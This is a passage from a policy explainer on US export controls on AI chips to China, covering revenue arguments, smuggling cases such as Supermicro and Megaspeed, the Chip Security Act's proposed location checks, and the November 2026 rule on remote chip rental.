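| Nvidia's H200 sales to China, quarter to July 2026 | Under $0.9 billion |
| Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China, quarter to October 2026 | $2.4 billion |
| Nvidia's total revenue, quarter to October 2026 | $115.8 billion |

If the $50 billion is a yearly figure, it equals about 11 per cent of Nvidia's annual revenue at its latest rate. That is a lot of money, but even without it, Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter was 103 per cent higher than a year earlier. In August, Nvidia had already left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast, even though the first H200s had shipped, as Stan reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). The government's share would be smaller still, since a 25 per cent charge on $2.4 billion of sales would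 raise $600 million.

Supporters of sales say this revenue pays for research that keeps American chips ahead. But Nvidia is not short of cash for research. In the October quarter, it spent $9.2 billion on operating expenses, which include research, and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders.

A better version of the argument is that companies have more incentive to invest in research when they can sell to a larger market. An article in Lawfare, a legal and security publication, points to evidence that they do invest more. It also cites Federal Reserve researchers who found that export controls on chips had cut the market value of American companies by more than $150 billion, and that Chinese buyers had turned to other suppliers. The loss matters most for companies that cannot easily find other customers. While AI chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell other customers many of the chips that China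 would have bought, so it loses less revenue and less of its incentive to invest in research. If the AI boom ended and Nvidia had chips left over, the Chinese market would matter much more.

The Lawfare article proposes an industrial policy to accompany the controls, so that companies whose technology the government restricts would still have a reason to invest. It does not conclude that Washington should simply sell the chips.

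### What do the controls cost other countries?

Chips are small and easy to resell, so a government that wants to keep them out of China ends up supervising sales to many other countries. The Biden administration's abandoned quotas would have applied to about 120 countries, according to *Export Controls Beyond Security*. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that officials could not police every buyer, so they tried to reduce the surplus of chips that might reach China. A university in Poland, for example, would have faced a limit because a company in another country might resell chips to China.

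Stricter enforcement is already harming some buyers. By early December 2026 Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) also describes reports that Dell and Supermicro could not deliver servers that customers there had already ordered, and that banks had put loans for related projects on hold. Some of the data centres had Chinese tenants, but halting shipments to a whole country also affects companies with no connection to China.

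Export controls have strained alliances before. During the Cold War, the United States and its partners limited sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Mastanduno (2025) finds that CoCom caused tensions and jealousies that disrupted American alliances, even though conditions for cooperation were better then than they are now. He expects such conflicts to recur as controls expand and enforcement weakens.

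This is a serious problem for supporters of controls, because they need allied help. Japan and the Netherlands make much of the equipment that Chinese chip factories need. If a dispute over chip sales made either government less willing to restrict that equipment, China could make more of its own chips, and the controls would have eased the shortage they depend on.

Selling to China would not necessarily help other buyers. More H200s for Alibaba could mean fewer chips, or higher prices, for a company in India. Foreign governments that object to American limits also have few alternatives for now, since Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad.

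### Could China retaliate?

China can answer restrictions on chips with restrictions of its own. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals needed for the magnets in cars and missiles, and in 2025 it limited exports of several of them. Rhodium Group expects concern about retaliation to be one reason Washington won't commit fully to strict controls.

This is a reason to prepare before tightening the rules, for instance by finding other suppliers of rare earths. It is a weaker reason to sell H200s, which Beijing itself has kept out much of the time. New restrictions also don't always derail relations. BIS closed off much of China's access to rented chips days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, and the meeting still took place. China may still respond later, or respond more severely if Congress goes further.

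### Is security a cover for economic dominance?

Some critics doubt the official reasons for the controls. Wilkins (2026), in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, argues that politicians talk vaguely about national security when they really want to protect an economic order that the United States dominates. He cites a 2025 report for Congress that said American policy was partly meant to slow China's "development of competitive capabilities". He also quotes Chuck Schumer, the Senate's leading Democrat, who said the best tool for outcompeting China was to deny it advanced chips and manufacturing equipment.

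These statements show that economic rivalry is one motive, but the military concerns may still be valid, since the same model can help a bank and an intelligence service. Chip controls are also an odd way to protect American business, because they cost the country's largest chipmaker billions of dollars in sales, though they may help American AI developers. The government makes its security arguments harder to believe when it approves chip sales to companies on the Pentagon's list in return for a 25 per cent charge.

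Paul Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* makes a more limited criticism. The Biden administration promised a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few sensitive technologies. Triolo argues that the controls have grown to cover large parts of the semiconductor and computing industries. He is a partner in a firm that advises businesses on China, so his clients may have an interest in how far the controls reach. His argument is still a useful reminder that each extension needs its own security reason, and that a good case for restricting the B300 does not justify restricting everything that goes into a data centre.

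Controls might also fail as an economic strategy. Another article in Lawfare disputes the assumption that the United States can capture most of the economic gains from AI by keeping its best models from its rivals.

### How do the AI developers reply?

Anthropic and other supporters of controls, who expect AI to improve itself rapidly, reply to Huang that any benefit from keeping China dependent would take years to arrive, while an H200 sold now could help a Chinese developer immediately. If they are right about the pace of AI progress, Huawei's strength in 2032 matters little, but it matters a great deal if AI improves gradually, as Huang expects.

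Each side's position also suits its business. American developers compete with Chinese ones, but they also buy chips, so they may get more of them, or pay less, when fewer go to China. The companies' interests also differ on open models. Huang told the Senate that these models are important to America's freedom to innovate. They are also good for Nvidia, because anyone who runs one needs chips, and bad for companies that charge for access to their own models.

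Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, accused Huang of risking national security to raise Nvidia's profits (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang replied in his written statement that the government sets the policy and Nvidia's job is to comply. But Nvidia has also tried to influence that policy, and it has close ties to the White House. Huang disclosed that Trump called him twice while Huang was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return, Mollman and Feldman report.

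### Three possible policies

Rhodium Group's rough December 2026 estimates show how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese companies under tighter and looser controls. Under the looser "transactional" policy, Chinese companies rent chips from American cloud providers.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
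| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The table allows a rough test of Huang's claim that tighter controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. Suppose he is completely right, and strict controls lead to fast growth while a transactional policy leads to slow growth. The American advantage in 2030 would then be fivefold under either policy, but strict controls would have given a larger advantage in 2027. If Chinese chipmaking grows at the same speed either way, strict controls give a larger advantage throughout. The case for selling therefore depends mostly on what happens after 2030, when a smaller Chinese chip industry could be worth more to the United States than the lead it had given up, or on benefits other than compute, such as revenue and better relations with Beijing.

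The transactional scenario has one advantage over selling H200s outright. An American cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, so Washington would keep the leverage that it loses once a chip is shipped to China. But Beijing could see that too, and might limit how much computing power its companies rent.

Rhodium thinks a muddled policy between the two is the most likely outcome, partly because the influence of technology advisers in the White House rises and falls. Beijing would keep pursuing self-reliance, and Washington would get neither the full lead from strict controls nor much influence from trade. Rhodium also argues that neither of the clearer policies can work unless the United States stops chip smuggling and unregulated chip rental. A Chinese company that can get Blackwell chips from a smuggler has little reason to depend on licensed H200s.

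## How are chips smuggled, and would tracking them help?

Reselling a restricted Nvidia chip is legal inside China, so a smuggler's main problem is getting it there. Smugglers usually buy chips in the name of a company in a less restricted country, often in Southeast Asia, and then ship them to China. American officials can check the paperwork at the start of that journey but have few ways to find out where the chips end up. The Chip Security Act, which was in the defence bill text released on 8 December 2026, is meant to make that easier.

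### How diversion works

CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* divides smuggling into four stages: buying the chips, evading customs controls, getting the goods out of port and moving them through other countries. The biggest prosecution so far shows how prosecutors think this works in practice. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges in March 2026 against three men, including Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of an American server maker. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) identifies the company as Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that:

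1. Liaw and a manager in Supermicro's Taiwan office had a company in Southeast Asia order servers containing restricted chips, supposedly for its own use.
2. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and delivered them to the buyer by way of Taiwan.
3. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.
4. The defendants put thousands of non-working replicas in the places where the buyer was supposed to be keeping the real servers, ready for inspectors.

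Surveillance cameras recorded the third man and a broker preparing replica servers for a visit by the Commerce Department. They used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas. The buyer had ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a Chinese citizen, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to the case. Liaw was then awaiting trial, and Shao and the Taiwan manager were fugitives, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). In a separate case, prosecutors accuse three people of using Thai companies' names to buy servers meant for China, according to the department's *Chinese National and Two US Citizens Charged*.

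Smugglers also work on a much smaller scale. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in all, that had passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, bundled into larger contracts with little-known suppliers.

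### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. The estimate combines the results of two methods.

Epoch AI's first estimate starts with indictments and news investigations, which together describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing. Epoch AI lowers that figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that about a quarter of diversion is detected, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

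The second method estimates smuggling from the market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. CNAS, the think tank where Egan and Sanders work, had already used this method for 2024 (CNAS 2025).

| Estimate | Period | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
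| CNAS, from sellers in China | 2024 only | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk, extending the CNAS figure | To end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from reported diversion | To end of 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from sellers in China | To end of 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

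These estimates support one another less than they seem to, because three of the first four use the CNAS model of the Chinese market. Only the diversion estimate draws mainly on separate evidence, and nearly 90 per cent of the chips in it come from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. If the chips missing from Megaspeed turned up in a Malaysian warehouse, Epoch AI's starting figure would fall by 39 per cent. Epoch AI may also have counted some chips twice, because it treated the two cases as separate and the December indictment connects them.

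China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap may have innocent causes, since countries classify goods differently and not every server contains restricted chips. Still, the gap makes it harder to believe that smuggling through Malaysia is negligible.

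Smuggling appears to have grown quickly. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is three times its estimate for 2024, partly because the April 2025 ban on the H20 gave Chinese buyers another reason to use the black market. Roughly half of the chips smuggled in 2025 may have been Blackwells, which are better than any chip China can buy legally. The total could have risen or fallen since then. Sales of the H200 give some buyers a legal alternative, and investigators have broken up several large operations.

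### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. In October 2023, BIS extended its controls to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. About three weeks later, according to McGuire, who cites The New York Times, a holding company owned by a Chinese citizen named Alice Huang transferred Megaspeed to a newly created Singapore company. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider four days after the transfer.

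At that point the company had no customers and no experience running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then obtained a large commitment from Alibaba and billions of dollars in financing. Suppliers shipped it chips without licences because on paper it was Singaporean.

By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of hardware, including at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia had catalogued servers containing about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so are the main public evidence of smuggling apart from the indictment. They might have gone to China, but they might also have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia had not counted.

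Greenwood and Cameron report in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* that the Commerce and Justice Departments say they have been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. The departments asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list a month later. But McGuire writes that other Nvidia customers, possibly including Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur, kept selling to Megaspeed. Inspur is on the Entity List, but companies could sell to Aivres without a licence because the controls did not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

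Prosecutors allege in the December indictment that Shao used his own companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military. They also say one of his companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems. Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants.

Megaspeed says there is "no evidence" that it broke export rules. In a December 2025 statement, which it still stood by in November 2026, it cited inspections over six months by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia said the claims had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked".

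Jensen Huang was less definite under oath, and his testimony is hard to reconcile with "debunked". On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, his first acknowledgement of this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He said that Nvidia had not knowingly diverted chips and had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled any. But he also said that Nvidia was still investigating, and that Megaspeed had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

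Senators also asked Huang about his affair with Alice Huang, who is no relation and whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of working with Beijing. He said he did not think she was a spy and denied giving her sensitive information.

He did not say how many chips Megaspeed had received. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what the company knew and when. The public record gives good reason to suspect that Megaspeed existed to serve Chinese customers. Serving them would not by itself prove smuggling, since Chinese companies could often legally rent chips that stayed abroad.

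### What would the Chip Security Act require?

Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate in May 2025. It applied to the chips in control list entry 3A090 and to computers containing them, under entry 4A090. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that each product would need a "chip security mechanism" before export. This might be a regular location check over the internet or software that confirms the chip's identity. Sellers would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it.

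The bill has supporters in both parties. It had nine sponsors in the Senate and 33 in the House when ASF and GeoComply, a company that sells location-checking technology, published *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

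The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version that month. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Commerce would have up to a year, longer than in the original bill, to require mechanisms that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. It could choose from about four kinds, including periodic inspections at the buyer's site. The duty applies "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law.

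This flexibility could make the law much weaker than its name suggests. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that by the autumn, the options in the draft included statements from companies about where their chips were. In the Supermicro case, the accused allegedly provided false statements of this kind. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, also rightly points out that the bill does not require inspections to be unannounced. The replica servers are an example of how a smuggler could use advance notice to deceive inspectors.

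AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported that negotiators then put the Chip Security Act into the defence bill, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act and a bill on chipmaking equipment. The House Rules Committee was due to consider the text on 9 December, with final votes in both chambers to follow, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). How much tracking the law would lead to depends largely on which mechanism Commerce chooses.

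### How can a chip prove where it is?

The strictest option is a ping, a short message that a chip must answer. A satellite-positioning receiver would be more precise, but a smuggler could feed it false signals. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends timing the chip's reply, because nobody can make a signal travel faster than light. A check would go like this:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
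2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip has answered.
4. The server measures how long the exchange took and works out the farthest away the chip could be.

The last step uses a simple formula:

**maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2**

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a request to a chip that should be in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia, and the reply arrives 4 milliseconds later. The chip can be at most 300 × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometres away. The Chinese island of Hainan is more than 1,900 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not there or anywhere on the Chinese mainland.

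If the chip were in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, a reply would take at least 17 milliseconds, and in practice 26 or more, because light travels about a third slower in glass cables. A smuggler could not shorten this delay by routing the message through a computer in Johor, since the message would still have to go to Shenzhen and back.

The smuggler could cheat by copying the secret key from the chip to a computer in Johor, which would then respond in place of the chip. The method is therefore only as secure as the hardware that protects the key. Still, a ping would have caught the replica servers at once, because a server with no working chip cannot sign a response.

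### The objections

A slow reply is weak evidence of smuggling. If the chip in Johor takes 40 milliseconds to answer, the formula puts it within 6,000 kilometres of the server, an area that includes most of China but also Johor. The delay could be due to smuggling or a congested network. Servers in more places can narrow the possibilities, but someone may still have to visit the site. If regulators checked two million chips and 1 per cent failed for innocent reasons, they would have 20,000 false alarms, though many of those chips would probably be in the same building.

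A smuggler can also disconnect the chip so that it stops responding. This is suspicious only if the rules require chips to respond regularly and somebody keeps a record of which ones should.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours a central ping system backed by inspections. It concludes that the system would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a feasible but "non-trivial" cost. It also warns that the method has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. In a separate cost comparison, CSET found pings more cost-effective than relying on physical inspections.

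The industry's doubts about feasibility now look weaker. According to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond when asked about it. Even if Nvidia can build the feature, that doesn't show it would run reliably on millions of chips.

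Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* raises the more basic problem that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. A GPU in Singapore may serve an American company or a Chinese one. This is a serious limit, but it mostly concerns chips rented remotely, and location checks can still help stop physical smuggling.

Privacy is harder to settle. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says companies would hold the location data and tell the government only about credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But a company that profits from selling chips has a reason not to look hard for that evidence. CSET would therefore have a third party certified by BIS run the servers, which solves that problem but gives another organisation the locations of the world's AI chips. Either way, the check needs only the chip's identity and the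 timing of its reply, not access to the customer's data.

Opponents also compare the idea to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s with a built-in way for the government to read messages. The CAIS Action Fund replies that a location check decrypts nothing. This is a good answer to the comparison, but the check could still have accidental flaws. Any code that responds to outside messages gives hackers something new to attack, and a flaw in it could affect every data centre that uses the chip. A simple feature that can only sign a number would be much safer than one that could also shut the chip down remotely.

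Beijing has already made use of these fears. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any. Beijing also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, so its accusation is weak evidence of a backdoor. But foreign customers may believe it anyway, and CSIS asks whether tracking requirements would damage trust in American technology. Customers have some grounds for suspicion, because American agencies have secretly placed tracking devices in selected chip shipments, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

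Most of those customers are outside China, and for now they have few alternatives to Nvidia. On balance, the case for a narrow ping system seems good, provided that Commerce tests it first and treats a failed check as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of a crime.

### Who would follow up the leads?

Better detection of smuggling is of limited use if nobody can act on it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says that BIS's "extremely constrained resources" have made it almost impossible to crack down on smuggling. Large cases can also move slowly. In the Megaspeed investigation, officials noticed suspicious activity in 2024, but prosecutors did not publicly charge anyone with buying on Megaspeed's behalf until December 2026.

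Location checks could save inspectors time by showing them where to go, but would also create work. BIS took on more work in November 2026, when it began requiring licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to McGuire. Officials can now examine a buyer before the chips leave, if they have time to look beyond the paperwork.

CNAS wants chipmakers and distributors to investigate their buyers more thoroughly, and it suggests that BIS use its existing powers to make companies report exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. Those reports would have included each sale to Megaspeed by another Nvidia customer, even when the sale needed no licence.

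Another proposal is to pay informants. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that BIS collects from the cases they report. Rewards seem well suited to exposing large smuggling schemes, because moving thousands of servers and building thousands of fake ones takes salespeople, brokers, warehouse staff and shippers. Any of them might report the smuggling for a reward rather than risk prison. Rewards would work best against companies with money in the United States, since BIS cannot easily collect a fine from a shell company that has already sent its chips to Shenzhen.

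## Can Chinese firms rent the chips they may not buy?

Until November 2026, Chinese firms could usually rent the chips they were barred from buying. American law regulated where AI chips went but placed few limits on who used them over a network, so a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's Blackwell chips could legally rent them in Malaysia. BIS now requires a licence for many of these arrangements, and the defence bill text released in December would probably write such a requirement into law.

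### Why renting did not count as an export

ECRA lets BIS control exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. When a company rents a chip abroad, the chip stays in place with its owner, so only data crosses the border. The law firm Baker McKenzie writes that BIS had not broadly regulated this kind of remote access.

The one partial exception was a 2025 BIS warning that giving Chinese companies access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a licence if it might help military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning relied on "catch-all" controls, which depend on what a supplier knows about how its customer will use an item, so a provider renting chips to a shopping company could easily conclude that the warning did not apply.

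A typical arrangement might work like this:

1. A company with headquarters outside China buys the chips and installs them in, say, Malaysia.
2. A Chinese developer rents them, and its engineers log in from China and upload their code and training data.
3. The chips train the model.
4. The developer downloads the finished weights to run in China, or leaves the model in Malaysia and serves its users from there.

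Distance is only a small obstacle to renting chips abroad. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a developer could download a model the size of Meituan's LongCat 2.0, about 1.6 terabytes, in about three and a half hours. If the developer ran the model abroad instead, the round trip between Shenzhen and Singapore would add a few hundredths of a second to each answer, which few users would notice.

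Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries have had much less freedom to buy chips, because the October 2023 rule's licence requirement depends on where the parent company is headquartered. But they could still rent chips from another company. ByteDance's Singapore office, for example, would have needed a licence to buy a server full of H100s, but not to rent the same server from a Singaporean company.

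### How much do they rent?

By ChinaTalk's rough estimate, Chinese companies were using about one million H100-equivalents in other countries in spring 2026, more than a third of all their compute.

Much less is known about individual contracts. The best-known provider is Megaspeed. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. If each counted as one H100, they would make up less than a tenth of ChinaTalk's figure. If that figure is roughly right, Chinese companies must have many other suppliers.

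Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported in mid-November that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more Nvidia-powered capacity abroad. The companies feared that the scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive would lead Washington to restrict remote access. BIS released its rule within days.

### What the November 2026 rule does

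Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to BIS's announcement (2026). Reuters reported that senior White House officials were discussing at the time whether to push out Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

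It is an "interim final rule", which means that it took effect, on 19 November, before the public could comment. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to send comments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a supplier now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer controlled AI chips if it knows that

- the chips will go into a data centre that provides computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo; and
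- the computing power provided to such companies exceeds 12 million TPP, either in one data centre or across several "linked" ones.

The limit equals about 757 H200s, 333 B200s or 222 B300s. A cluster of that size would need more than two years for the main training run of a model like Kimi K3, under the assumptions used earlier for ByteDance's H200s. Chinese companies would have to spread a million H100-equivalents over more than 1,300 unconnected data centres to keep each one under the limit.

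The rule applies worldwide, whoever owns the data centre. It also applies when an owner changes how it uses chips it already has, for instance by replacing a Malaysian bank with a large Chinese tenant. Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they carry on without one, they will "face future export restrictions". That threat should work best on companies that want to buy more American chips.

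A separate part of the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in those countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt from this part if the supplier reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia with these chips more easily than a Malaysian company can, but it still needs a licence to rent large amounts of compute to Alibaba.

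The rule also formally removed most of the Biden administration's abandoned framework of quotas, including its control on AI model weights. Companies had been unsure for 18 months which parts still applied.

### What the rule leaves open

The limit mainly restricts training, which is the rule's stated purpose, and restricts inference much less. By the earlier rough calculation, 757 H200s could run about 15,000 hacking agents at once, five times as many as a group would need to assign 100 agents to each of 30 targets. A Chinese developer could also serve its customers from many small sites, because copies of a finished model don't need to communicate with one another.

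Splitting up a training run is harder, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. The rule treats data centres as linked if they share resources and balance work as a single system. It is less clear how the rule applies if a customer rents 700 chips from each of ten unrelated companies and connects them itself. Each company might be unaware of the other rentals. The slow connections would make training inefficient, but the customer could still use each site for the smaller experiments that take up much of a developer's compute.

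The rule may also have a gap for chips inside the United States. It controls exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so it does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips located in Virginia.

Morrison Foerster also mentions an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses which videos TikTok shows its users. The same chips can train a language model, so a provider relying on this exception would need some way to check what its customer was using them for.

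The rule also makes what the law firm calls "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centre projects with Chinese customers. Providers that thought they were acting legally may now have to consider whether BIS could penalise them.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would address the gap in the statute by adding remote access to the activities that ECRA lets BIS control. The text printed in the Congressional Record (2026) defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the commerce secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

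| | November 2026 rule | Remote Access Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it controls | The supply of chips to a data centre, and changes in their use | The use of the chips over a network |
| Which customers | Companies based in, or with a parent in, China, Macau and other arms-embargoed places | Any foreign person, if the secretary finds a serious risk |
| Minimum size | More than 12 million TPP | None |
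| Supplier's state of mind | Knowledge | Can be as little as negligence, except for crimes |
| Status on 9 December 2026 | In force | Passed by the House but not the Senate |

The bill would allow BIS to write rules but would not ban anything by itself. It requires only that the secretary keep two congressional committees informed, although Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, told the House that it "demands that the administration act". Because the bill's definition doesn't list countries, a future secretary could use it against a customer in India or France, even though Michael Baumgartner described the bill as covering people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

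Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, gave the supporters' reason for the bill: "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either."

The House has passed the bill in two successive Congresses. It approved the first version by voice vote on 9 September 2024, and the Senate referred it to the Banking Committee the next day, according to Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 8152*. That version expired when the Congress ended in January 2025. A committee approved Representative Mike Lawler's new version 51 to 0, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to a U.S. Congress roll call. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, the last step listed in PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*.

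Low priority seems to have hindered the bill in the Senate as much as opposition did. Baker McKenzie doubted that senators would think it important enough for a normal debate and vote, but thought it might pass by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can stop.

Lawler also tried twice to attach the proposal to the defence bill, in September 2025 with *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* and in June 2026 with another amendment.

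### Is it in the defence bill?

The Act does not appear to be in the December 2026 text under its own name, but a similar requirement probably is. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) lists three chip measures in it, on chip tracking, chipmaking equipment and congressional power over exports. But it also reports Chris McGuire's view that the legislation would make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips.

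Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the AI OVERWATCH Act, one of the three measures, includes language on remote access backed by Senator Dave McCormick. If McGuire has described it correctly, it is stronger than Lawler's bill in one respect, because it would order Commerce to act rather than just allow it to. The House could vote on the defence bill within days, and neither chamber had taken a final vote when the text came out.

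A law would still matter now that BIS has issued its own rule, because a later administration could withdraw the rule as easily as this one withdrew the Biden quotas. A company could also challenge the rule's legal basis by quoting Lawler, who told the House that existing export controls "do not apply to remote access". BIS could reply that it is controlling the supply and use of chips, which ECRA already covers. ECRA also shields BIS's decisions from most ordinary court review.

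### Can a provider know who is using its chips?

Cloud companies can't easily tell who their final customers are. A customer may be a shell company, or may sublet the chips it rents. Smaller providers have little experience of tracing owners through several countries. Reading customers' data to find out what they are doing would drive many customers away.

The 12 million TPP limit makes the problem easier to manage. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, renting 757 H200s for a year would cost about $13 million. A company signing a contract that large can reasonably expect questions about its owners and funding. The provider can also see, without looking at the data, when hundreds of chips run at nearly full power for weeks, which suggests training.

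Johnson quotes the rule as requiring "robust due diligence", including checks for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. A provider cannot protect itself by not asking, because BIS's definition of "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. A careful provider might still have trouble with a customer like Megaspeed, which became Singaporean on paper when its owner transferred it to a new company. If that customer served Alibaba, the provider would also have to find out who its customer's customers were.

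The Remote Access Security Act could go further by penalising negligence. That would encourage more thorough checks, but it might also lead providers to refuse any customer with Chinese links, including small companies that pose no risk. The checks are also much less useful against hackers, who need so few chips that they stay far below the limit and who can lie about who they are, as the group that used Claude did.

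### Would Chinese customers move to other clouds?

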